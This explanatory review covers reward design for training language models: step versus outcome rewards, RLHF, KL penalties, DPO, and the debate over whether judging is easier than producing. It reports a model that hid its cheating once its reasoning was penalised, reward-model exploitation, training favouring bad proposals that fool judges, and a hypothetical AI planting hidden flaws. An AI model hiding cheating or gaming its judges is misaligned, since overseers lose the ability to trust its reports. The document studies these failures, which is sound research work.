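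Palandye and colleagues also conclude that process rewards led to better reasoning, but their figures do not support this. In a sample of 45 problems, the reasoning was valid in 22% of solutions from the model rewarded for its steps, compared with 40% from the model rewarded for its final answers. The first model's solutions were longer and contradicted themselves more often. A model trained on both rewards, with 90% of the weight on steps, produced valid reasoning in 60% of solutions, so rewarding the final answer may help keep the steps valid.

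A program can also produce step labels from outcomes. It takes an unfinished solution, has the model complete it several times, and counts how many completions are correct. If two out of eight are correct when they start just before a step, and six out of eight when they start just after it, the step has raised the estimated chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75. The increase of 0.5 is the step's estimated advantage.

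*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* proves that advantages make sound step rewards, whichever policy completes the solutions, but that the chances of success themselves can be misleading. Added up over an attempt, the advantages equal, on average, the difference in expected return between the policy in training and the one that completed the solutions, so maximising them maximises the return. Maximising the sum of success chances can instead favour a policy that spends many steps in promising positions over one that has a higher expected return. The method suits mathematics, where checking another answer takes almost no effort. If a person had to judge every completion, labelling one step this way would take 16 verdicts.

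### Reasons to leave the steps unjudged

Step labels can be wrong in ways that outcome labels are not. A trainer might mark down AlphaGo's famous move. Similarly, a program that compares each step with a reference solution gives no credit for reaching the right answer by a different method.

A model can also learn to exploit a flawed step scorer. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on multiplied step scores, its solutions to hard problems averaged 0.51 on the process reward model used in training, but only 0.03 on a different one. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both trained models gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time, so the higher training score did not reflect better mathematics. The first model had learned to write in a tidy, step-by-step format that the training reward model scored highly.

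Another argument concerns the reasoning that a language model writes while working on a problem. People can read it to check whether the model is cheating, but it may become less honest if training penalises what it contains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for this from a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning and was not part of any production model.

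Over the run, cheating-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If total cheating also rose by 26%, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

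This evidence comes from one small run and its comparison, and concerns penalties for signs of cheating. Marking a line of algebra as wrong is a different kind of feedback, and the run doesn't show that it would teach a model to hide its errors. The reward for the outcome presumably still favoured cheating, so the model could keep that reward by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone preserves it as evidence, but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.

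A judge who watches the whole attempt can take the steps into account without rating each one. For example, they can mark a robot down for knocking a mug off the table while it folds a shirt. A judge who sees only a photograph of the folded shirt wouldn't know about the mug.

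## Full responses of language models as judged outcomes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models, the judged outcome is the *full response*, the whole text that the model returns to a prompt. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a person compares the finished response with another. A reward model learns to predict these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

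The reward model is usually a language model itself. Engineers add a small final layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### One action or many

Researchers describe the writing of a response in two ways. In the first, the whole response is a single action. The model sees a prompt, picks one of all possible texts and receives a reward, and the episode ends. This one-step problem is called a *contextual bandit*. In the second, each token is an action, the situation is the text so far, and the only reward comes after the last token.

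The two descriptions fit together because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and each term on the right is the log probability of one token given everything before it. If every token gets the same credit, making the response more likely is the same update as making each of its tokens more likely. The two descriptions stop being equivalent once an algorithm gives some tokens more credit than others.

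Treating the response as one action allows simpler algorithms. *Back to Basics* (2024) points out that it permits REINFORCE, the equal-credit method from the previous section, with the average of past rewards as the baseline, which needs no value function. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal is that the model doesn't have to explore how its environment behaves, because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result.

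The token-level description makes it easier to work out which part of a response contributed to the score. A value function can predict the final score from an unfinished text, and a sharp fall in the prediction may show where the response went wrong. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) prefers this description because it matches how the model writes and allows a reward for each token. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes that with one reward per response, the tokens in the middle get no feedback of their own except from a penalty for departing from the starting model. The 2023 survey describes one remedy, dividing the score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention to each, although a token can receive attention without having contributed to the score.

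Standard practice mixes the two descriptions, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q*. The reward model learns to score whole responses, while the usual algorithm, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), trains the policy token by token. PPO estimates an advantage for each token and removes the incentive to change the token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one round of updates.

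### What changes when the outcome is a text

Two responses can start from exactly the same prompt, whereas two clips of a robot may start from different positions. Comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point, but this is harmless here because each response gets one score whatever its length, so adding a constant to every score doesn't favor longer responses. However, when people compare only responses to the same prompt, scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

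A judge can read all of a language model's response, whereas a camera may miss part of what a robot does. But the judge may not be able to check whether the response is correct, since a false date looks the same as a true one and a wrong response can still be persuasive.

The reward also doesn't depend on anything that happens after the response. If somebody follows the model's recipe and the cake collapses, the reward stays the same. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at first asked judges whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text.

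### The penalty for leaving the starting model

An Atari agent starts by pressing buttons at random and has little to lose. A language model already writes fluent text, which training can spoil. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

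Both averages are over responses that the policy generates. Here r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the starting model, or *reference*. The second average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The starting model writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The unchanged model has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty. A policy that always writes the third response has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The best policy has probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Its average reward is 1.35 and its penalty is 0.32, which leaves 1.03.

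These probabilities come from a formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by e to the power of its reward over β. In the example this gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.79, makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 10, the probabilities hardly change from their starting values, ending at 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. With β at 0.1, the policy writes the third response more than 99.9% of the time.

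To see why the formula is right, solve it for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest when the policy equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. So a response the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

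Nobody can compute Z for real text, because it is a sum over every possible response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to continue stories by 24 tokens, which allows more than 10^112 continuations. Reinforcement learning can only approach the ideal policy. On a test task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them with the formula. After training on 2 million continuations, their policy's reward was still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

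The penalty preserves grammar, and Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep the responses varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. In their story tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because they asked judges only about style and relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward:

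$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the third response went from 0.2 to 0.53, which gives a log ratio of 0.97. The second went from 0.3 to 0.29, which gives −0.03. The log ratios differ by 1, exactly the difference between the two responses' rewards. Each log ratio is lower than the response's reward by log Z, or 1.03, which is the same for every response to the prompt.

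The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy they were training straight into the loss for comparisons. Let s(y) be β times the log ratio for response y, calculated from the policy in training. The loss is then

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log \sigma\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w is the response the judge preferred, and y_l is the one rejected. This method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log ratios are zero and every comparison is a predicted tie. Each update then makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order get more weight. The weight is 0.88 if the rejected response is ahead by 2 points and 0.12 if it is behind by 2 points. Without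 these weights, the model could degenerate.

DPO trains no second network and needs no new responses during training. But it still has a reward function, since β times the log ratio gives any response a score, and it makes the same assumption about how people choose. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such scores can represent any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. The same weights now encode both what counts as good and how to produce it, so engineers can no longer check the two separately.

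In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, a separate reward model often still helps, perhaps because learning to judge responses is easier than learning to write good ones. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new kinds of response that the policy begins to write. The Pong agent trained only on judgements collected at the start had the same problem.

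Although the original derivation treats a response as one action, Rafailov and colleagues showed in *From r to Q* that DPO also works token by token. The log ratio for a single token, multiplied by β, equals the token's reward plus the change in the expected value of the text. Adding this change is potential shaping, which comparisons of whole responses cannot detect. DPO therefore assigns credit to individual tokens, but many other ways of dividing the total among them fit the judgements equally well.

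*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* extends its result about coverage to DPO and proves that the records need to cover only the individual steps of good behaviour, which can exponentially reduce the amount of data needed. This gain disappears for ordinary text because the situation at the last token includes every earlier token, so covering that step means covering the whole response. The result is more useful for agents that can reach the same situation by different routes.

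### From short stories to instructions

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Judges read an excerpt and picked the best of four continuations, which let them compare more options for each excerpt they read. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the model's style. Judges preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time when the goal was "positive and happy" text and 86% when it was vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

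Summarisation was harder, and after 60,000 labels the model had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Judges still preferred its summaries to human ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and they liked a program that copied the first three sentences even better. Copying kept the summaries accurate in 26 of the 30 Reddit cases that the researchers checked, compared with 8 of 30 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. The researchers had told judges to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instructions about copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some judges looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

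Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by working more closely with their judges. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and gave regular feedback. They also collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, instead of using each label almost at once, which made poor work easier to catch. The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

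A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained using 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, beat the human summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries beat them 43% of the time. Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for them over the human summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. The people who wrote the posts also wrote the human summaries, so these results don't show that the models would beat a careful editor. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the work on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes.

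Ouyang and colleagues moved from a single task to almost any prompt a customer might submit. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, in three stages with the help of about 40 contractors. First, the model learned to imitate responses that the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these rankings. Finally, they used PPO to train the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. They describe this last stage as a bandit environment, which presents a prompt, scores the response and ends the episode, but they applied the KL penalty at every token.

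Judges preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the response should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but mixing in ordinary text prediction largely fixed this.

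Customers wrote the prompts and contractors judged the responses, so the judges had to infer what each customer wanted. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only its own judges' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by the judges they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. This is good evidence that the judges' standard carried over to similar contractors, but weaker evidence that it would carry over to the public.

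### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Preference training is now one stage among several. Lambert describes how Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, was trained on about a million examples of instructions and responses, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally by reinforcement learning with programmatic rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, relies more on programmatic rewards. It trains on reasoning problems until progress levels off, then learns from about 800,000 selected responses, and finally combines training on reasoning problems with training on rewards from preference reward models.

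Both kinds of reward usually score the completed response. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such rewards can work better than step scores in reinforcement learning, where step scores are noisier and easier to exploit. Step scores are often more useful for choosing among finished solutions. For tasks that no program can check, some developers have a model score each response against a written list of criteria.

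The selected responses in such recipes come from *rejection sampling*. The model writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the language model learns to imitate the best. Engineers can keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, the second rule keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't make scores comparable across prompts, so the second rule may favor prompts that happen to get high scores rather than good responses. *Best-of-n* sampling uses the same ranking but returns the top response to the user, without further training.

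The KL penalty has remained through most of these changes, but methods apply it in different places. PPO-based training usually subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Many teams make only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's own limit on policy changes never takes effect and the penalty is the main restraint.

By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models, for example in coding, and then combining them. In *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, one final model learns from all the specialists while training on its own responses. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A reward on full responses can therefore affect the final model indirectly if it is used to train the specialists.

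### Conversations and agents that use tools

If somebody plans a holiday with a language model over ten exchanges, the outcome is the plan, and each response is only part of the attempt. The simplest approach is to treat the conversation so far as a long prompt and have a judge compare two possible next replies, so that everything above still applies. Lambert describes a similar division for training by imitation. Engineers split a conversation into one example per reply, and leave the user's words out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write the user's side.

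But a judge who sees only the next reply must guess what it will lead to, as must a judge who sees only a two-second clip. A question about the budget may look worse than an immediate list of hotels, even if it would lead to a better travel plan. Judging the whole conversation avoids this guesswork, and Lambert notes that researchers can model a conversation as a longer episode. The user's replies then become part of the environment, so the outcome depends partly on chance.

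Rafailov and colleagues suggested in 2024 that DPO could extend to conversations. Their token-level derivation assumes that each action has a fixed effect, which is true of adding a token but not of asking a person a question. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which deals with agents whose weights a developer can't change, writes the solution of the KL-penalised objective for whole trajectories:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

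This is the best distribution if the agent can freely choose among trajectories. Suppose instead that an agent can answer at once, for a reward of 1, or ask a question first. Half of all users reply helpfully, for a reward of 2, and the other half give up, for a reward of 0. Both choices have an average reward of 1, so an agent that starts by asking half of the time has no reason to change. Under the formula, applied to whole conversations with β at 1, the agent would ask 61% of the time and 88% of those users would reply helpfully. The agent can't control how users reply, so a method that relied on the formula here would favour gambles.

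Tools separate the response from the outcome even further. If an agent reports that it has booked a table, the outcome is the entry in the restaurant's system, and someone who judges the message judges only a report. The gap is smallest when the agent uses tools to research an answer, because the user still receives a text that a judge can read. For coding agents, developers such as the Qwen Team run tests on the changed project instead of scoring what the agent wrote about it. Where no such test exists, a judge would have to inspect the files, bookings or messages that the agent left behind. A fair comparison of two attempts also requires both to start from the same state, which engineers can arrange by restoring a code project but not when the first attempt has an effect they can't undo, such as sending an email.

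## The argument that judging is easier than producing

The researchers who trained a simulated robot to do a backflip had no reward function for the movement, but they could tell a good flip from a bad one. Leike and colleagues expect many tasks to be like this. Their Assumption 2 is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", and they infer that people can train agents on tasks that they could not solve themselves. Step by step, the argument is:

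1. For many tasks, people recognise a good outcome more easily than they produce one.
2. They can do this without knowing which actions led to the outcome.
3. A reward model can learn to predict their judgements from as many examples as they can afford to give.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm can find behaviour that the reward model scores highly.
5. So people can train agents to do what they cannot do themselves.

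People must be able to judge outcomes well enough to teach an agent, even if they can't produce those outcomes themselves. It isn't enough for judging to be easier than producing. Judging a design for a fusion reactor is probably easier than producing one, but most people can do neither, and an agent learns nothing useful from a judge who is guessing.

### What "easier" can mean

Leike and colleagues suggest that "easier" could refer to the labour, effort or number of insights a task requires, or to its difficulty as defined in computational complexity theory. Factoring 8,051 takes either a lot of trial and error or an insight, such as noticing that it is 90² − 7². Checking the answer only requires multiplying 83 by 97.

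Jan Leike, the lead author, later estimated in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Review committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that either committee was right.

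Complexity theory makes the comparison more exact. P is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check that quickly. Suppose someone must set 100 switches to satisfy a long list of rules, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 20 is on". Checking one setting against the list takes an instant, but there are about 10^30 settings. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no method of finding a setting that satisfies the rules stays fast for every list as the number of switches grows.

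This comparison provides limited support for Assumption 2. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a forum post quoted in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* reduces the lesson to "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". The definition also guarantees easy checking only for "yes" answers. One working setting proves that the switch problem has a solution, but there may be no short proof that no setting works. A judge can quickly confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 100 kilometres, but confirming that it is the shortest possible may be very hard.

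For some tasks, judging is harder than producing. Anybody who can program can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Leike points out that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and that encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. A producer can stick to what they understand, while a judge has to assess whatever they are given. The judge can make the task much easier by rejecting anything that isn't clearly right, such as a program that doesn't obviously stop, but this also rejects some good work.

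When a problem has only one right answer, a judge who can solve it can always check someone else's answer by solving the problem and comparing the answers. This doesn't work when there are many good answers. For example, a programmer who can write a secure program may still be unable to tell whether another programmer's program is secure.

For a reward model, "easier" can also mean needing fewer examples to learn. A network would probably need far fewer examples to learn that no digit may repeat in a row of a sudoku than to learn how to solve a hard one. Swamy and colleagues suggest this kind of difference as one reason that training a separate reward model often helps. But people may find judging hard even on a task where a network can easily learn to do it.

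### Whether people can tell good outcomes from bad ones

Leike's essay gives everyday examples of judging being easier than producing. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match that they could never play in, shoppers can compare phones that they could not build, and managers can judge employees' work in far less time than it took to do. Selection explains why some of these examples fit. Few people would watch a sport they could not follow, so popular sports were always likely to be easy to judge. Leike also notes that buyers judge nutritional supplements badly. Supplements often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and finding out takes expensive laboratory equipment.

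Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation of the answer to a yes-or-no question. This works well when the explanation points to something specific, such as a bug. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that it is much easier to check a bug that somebody has pointed out than to find it. But if the answer is that a program has no bugs, there may be nothing to point to. A full explanation would have to cover the whole program, and checking it could take as long as reviewing the code from scratch.

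John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people judge even household goods well. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he lists things around his house, such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator, and claims that researching one in depth would usually reveal flaws he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, he has often had a sore neck from a badly placed screen and needed some time to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice, and Wentworth expects similar problems when people delegate research to AI.

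In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that judging is easy, when the claim is only that judging is easier than producing. The reader argued that a hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against that claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another reader said that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed merits, such as clever design decisions, that they would never have thought of.

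Wentworth replied that buyers do get the qualities they can check, but that these seldom include everything that matters to them. For a dangerous AI system, he argued, a single essential property that nobody can check would make it unsafe to delegate the work. The first objection describes Assumption 2 correctly, but Wentworth's examples count against the conclusion, which depends on how good the judge is in absolute terms. It is unclear how common such examples are. Wentworth thinks his claim about household goods could be tested, but that this would be very costly, so for now the claim rests on his impressions.

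Wentworth presented all this as a disagreement with Paul Christiano, the lead author of the experiments with short clips. According to Wentworth, Christiano thinks that judging is generally easy. Christiano makes a more specific claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of disaster from AI. He writes that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He offers this as a summary of practical experience, without detailed argument.

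In an online exchange with Wentworth in the same year, Christiano said that the size of the gap varies by domain. He thought it was huge in mathematics and in parts of physics and computer science, small in fields that rest on complicated judgements, and in between for research on *alignment*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Wentworth answered that judging is easy only where researchers have found precise definitions of the things they study, and that alignment researchers have not yet found them. Christiano replied that recognising a good definition is also easier than inventing one. Even if he is right, somebody still has to invent the definition before judges can rely on it.

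### What the judge can leave to the algorithm

Judging is also easier because the judge can leave credit assignment to the learning algorithm. One of Wentworth's examples shows when this can fail. A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product, which fails at launch. The failure is easy to judge, but the worker who made a connector can't tell from it whether the connector was at fault. A learning algorithm could compare many launches, some with good connectors and some with bad ones, but this company has only one launch.

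The reward model must then learn to predict the judge's verdicts. Leike and colleagues think this is realistic because most people manage to learn what others want, and because neural networks already learn concepts that are hard to define, such as what makes cats look different from dogs. Leike regards the experiments on summaries as the first convincing evidence that language models can learn from vague goals. However, if all the judges overlook the same fault, a model that predicts their verdicts perfectly will miss it too.

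The algorithm also has to find good behaviour before it can reinforce it. Doctors could recognise a cure from the results of a trial, but if an agent proposed molecules at random, they would probably see only failures.

### Ranking proposals and never accepting a bad one

A judge can be good at finding promising proposals and still accept many bad ones. Leike discusses this problem for AI-written alignment proposals in a comment collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*. He considers a strong claim, that people can tell every good proposal from every bad one, or at least never accept a bad one. If it were true, he says, ordinary reward modelling should in principle be enough to train an AI system to do useful alignment research. He thinks it is probably false, although he is less sure about the first systems that can do such research. He is more optimistic about a weaker claim,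 that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at producing them with the same assistance.

The difference is large when good proposals are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are good, and a judge is equally reliable on good and bad ones.

| How often the judge is right | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
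| 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |

The judge who is right 90% of the time is still useful for ranking. Someone who tests the accepted proposals one at a time will find a good one about every 12 tests, compared with every 100 if they pick proposals at random. But if nobody can test the proposals before acting on them, 11 out of 12 decisions to go ahead will be mistakes.

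Leike points out that accepting bad proposals is much worse than rejecting good ones, because a computer can generate more proposals to replace the ones the judge rejected. A strict judge who accepted only 10 of the 100 good proposals and one of the 9,900 bad ones would do as well by the measure in the last column as the judge who is right 99.9% of the time.

A second judge can help if the two judges make independent mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 proposals are good, and each judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad proposals, both judges will accept 81 good proposals and 99 bad ones. This raises the share of accepted proposals that are good from 8% with one judge to 45% with two. If the judges make the same mistakes, the second doesn't raise this share.

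### Why training needs another premise

The judge in the table filters a fixed set of proposals, but training changes what the agent writes. Suppose an accepted proposal earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, and the judge who is right 90% of the time always gives the same proposal the same verdict. Training then makes every accepted proposal more likely by the same factor, according to the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty. If the penalty is weak enough, the agent writes almost nothing that the judge would reject. Good proposals rise from 1% to 8% of what the agent writes, and bad proposals that fool the judge rise from 10% to 92%.

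If a bad but convincing proposal is easier to find than a good one, the training algorithm may find it first and settle on it. If the judge gives grades instead of a yes or no, training will favour whichever proposals impress the judge most, including any bad ones that look better than the good ones. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earned a high reward.

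The argument therefore also needs the premise that the outcomes that training finds and the judge rates highly are in fact good. Assumption 2 doesn't guarantee this, because a person may judge ordinary outcomes very well and still be wrong about the unusual ones that an algorithm finds by searching for high scores.

Leike acknowledges in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that an input designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than an ordinary one. Even superhuman Go programs have weaknesses that simple strategies can exploit. He also imagines a malicious AI system that plants a hidden flaw in another model by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A human reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code might be dangerous to run, the reviewer can't test it, so rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Leike still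 expects imperfect measures of quality to be useful for a while before training exploits them too heavily.

Wentworth and Christiano also argued about this problem in their exchange. Wentworth argued that among all possible ten-page proposals that would look good to a judge, the ones that are also good should be exponentially rarer, because they must meet an additional, complicated condition. Christiano objected that the same reasoning would apply to proposals written by people, and that it ignored the judge's skill. They eventually traced their disagreement to whether judging becomes easier than producing only when the judge is nearly perfect.

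The table supports Christiano as long as the set of proposals is fixed, because each improvement in the judge raises the share of good ones. Wentworth's concern becomes more serious the harder the agent searches, since a longer search is more likely to find the judge's remaining mistakes. Christiano partly agrees, writing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there is probably no reward function we would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to optimise as hard as possible. He has more hope for a reward function that becomes more capable along with the agent.

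### The argument applied to four tasks

A sudoku is a grid of 81 squares in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain the digits 1 to 9. Jason Wei uses it in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) as an example of a task that takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. The judge checks the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and confirms that the digits printed in the puzzle are unchanged, because otherwise an agent could hand in the same memorised grid every time. No wrong solution can pass these checks, however hard the agent searches for one. But a short program could do all of them, so the task doesn't need a human judge.

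The Minecraft waterfall task needs a human judge. Judging the waterfall takes less skill than making it, but it may not take less time, since the competition's judges spent more than five minutes on each comparison. Whether a picture is beautiful is largely a matter of opinion, so a careful judge can hardly be wrong about that. But a judge who saw only the final picture might credit an agent with making a natural waterfall that it had just walked up to. Watching the whole attempt would prevent this mistake.

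Investment advice is much harder to judge. A language model can write it in seconds, but the results take years to appear and depend heavily on luck. Suppose the advice beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly margin has a standard deviation of 15 points. It would take about 225 years of results for the average gain to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

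A judge who reads the advice on the day it is given can check the arithmetic, the fees, and whether the plan suits the person's age and debts. An explanation helps the judge check these parts, but it can't show whether a forecast will come true. Training on these judgements could therefore produce sensible, well-explained advice that also contains confident predictions nobody has been able to check.

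Leike and his critics disagree about how well people can judge alignment proposals. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Leike says that he finds it much easier to tell whether an idea is promising than to think of a good one. He adds that if judging were no easier than producing, human research would suffer too, because somebody who found a solution would struggle to convince others to use it. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that the more likely problem is that people are too easily convinced by arguments with hidden flaws, and pointed to the histories of philosophy and cryptography.

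Another participant answered that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than inventing it. Dai responded that designing AES, a widely used cipher, may have taken only about a tenth as much effort as learning what attacks a cipher must withstand. An expert today may be able to judge a cipher quickly, but only because cryptographers have already learned what those attacks are.

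The answer probably also depends on what the proposal contains. If it predicts that a training method will make models more honest, researchers can run an experiment. If it depends on a philosophical argument, they may be able to do little except think about it. Leike is not sure that judging is always easier in philosophy, and says that an AI could write a persuasive manifesto that is very hard to refute. Joe Carlsmith also expects evaluation to be harder for research that people can assess only by thinking about it. But his *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argues that automating experimental work could help researchers test and improve ways of evaluating the rest.

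## Experiments on the gap between judging and producing

Wentworth and Christiano argued about how much easier judging is than producing, mostly from experience and everyday examples. Researchers can measure the difference in a language model. They have the model write several answers to the same prompt and choose one, then check whether the chosen answers are better than its usual ones.

### How to measure the gap

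In *best-of-n* selection, a judge looks at n outputs for the same task and keeps the one they rank highest. The *generation-verification gap* is the average quality of the outputs kept in this way minus the average quality of a single output:

$$\text{gap}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(y_{\text{chosen from } n})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Q(y)\right]$$

Q is the quality of an output y by an outside standard, such as a stronger judge's verdict. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use a version in which the same model writes the outputs and chooses among them. They count any positive difference as a gap.

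A judge can show a gap between judging and producing and still be too unreliable to train an agent on. Suppose 20% of a model's stories are good. A flawless judge choosing between two of them will end up with a good one 36% of the time. A poor judge, who finds the good story in a mixed pair only 60% of the time, will still end up with a good one 23% of the time. Both judges therefore show a gap, because both rates are higher than the model's 20%.

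If quality and the judge's scores jointly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the size of the gap has a simple formula:

$$\text{gap}(n) = \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

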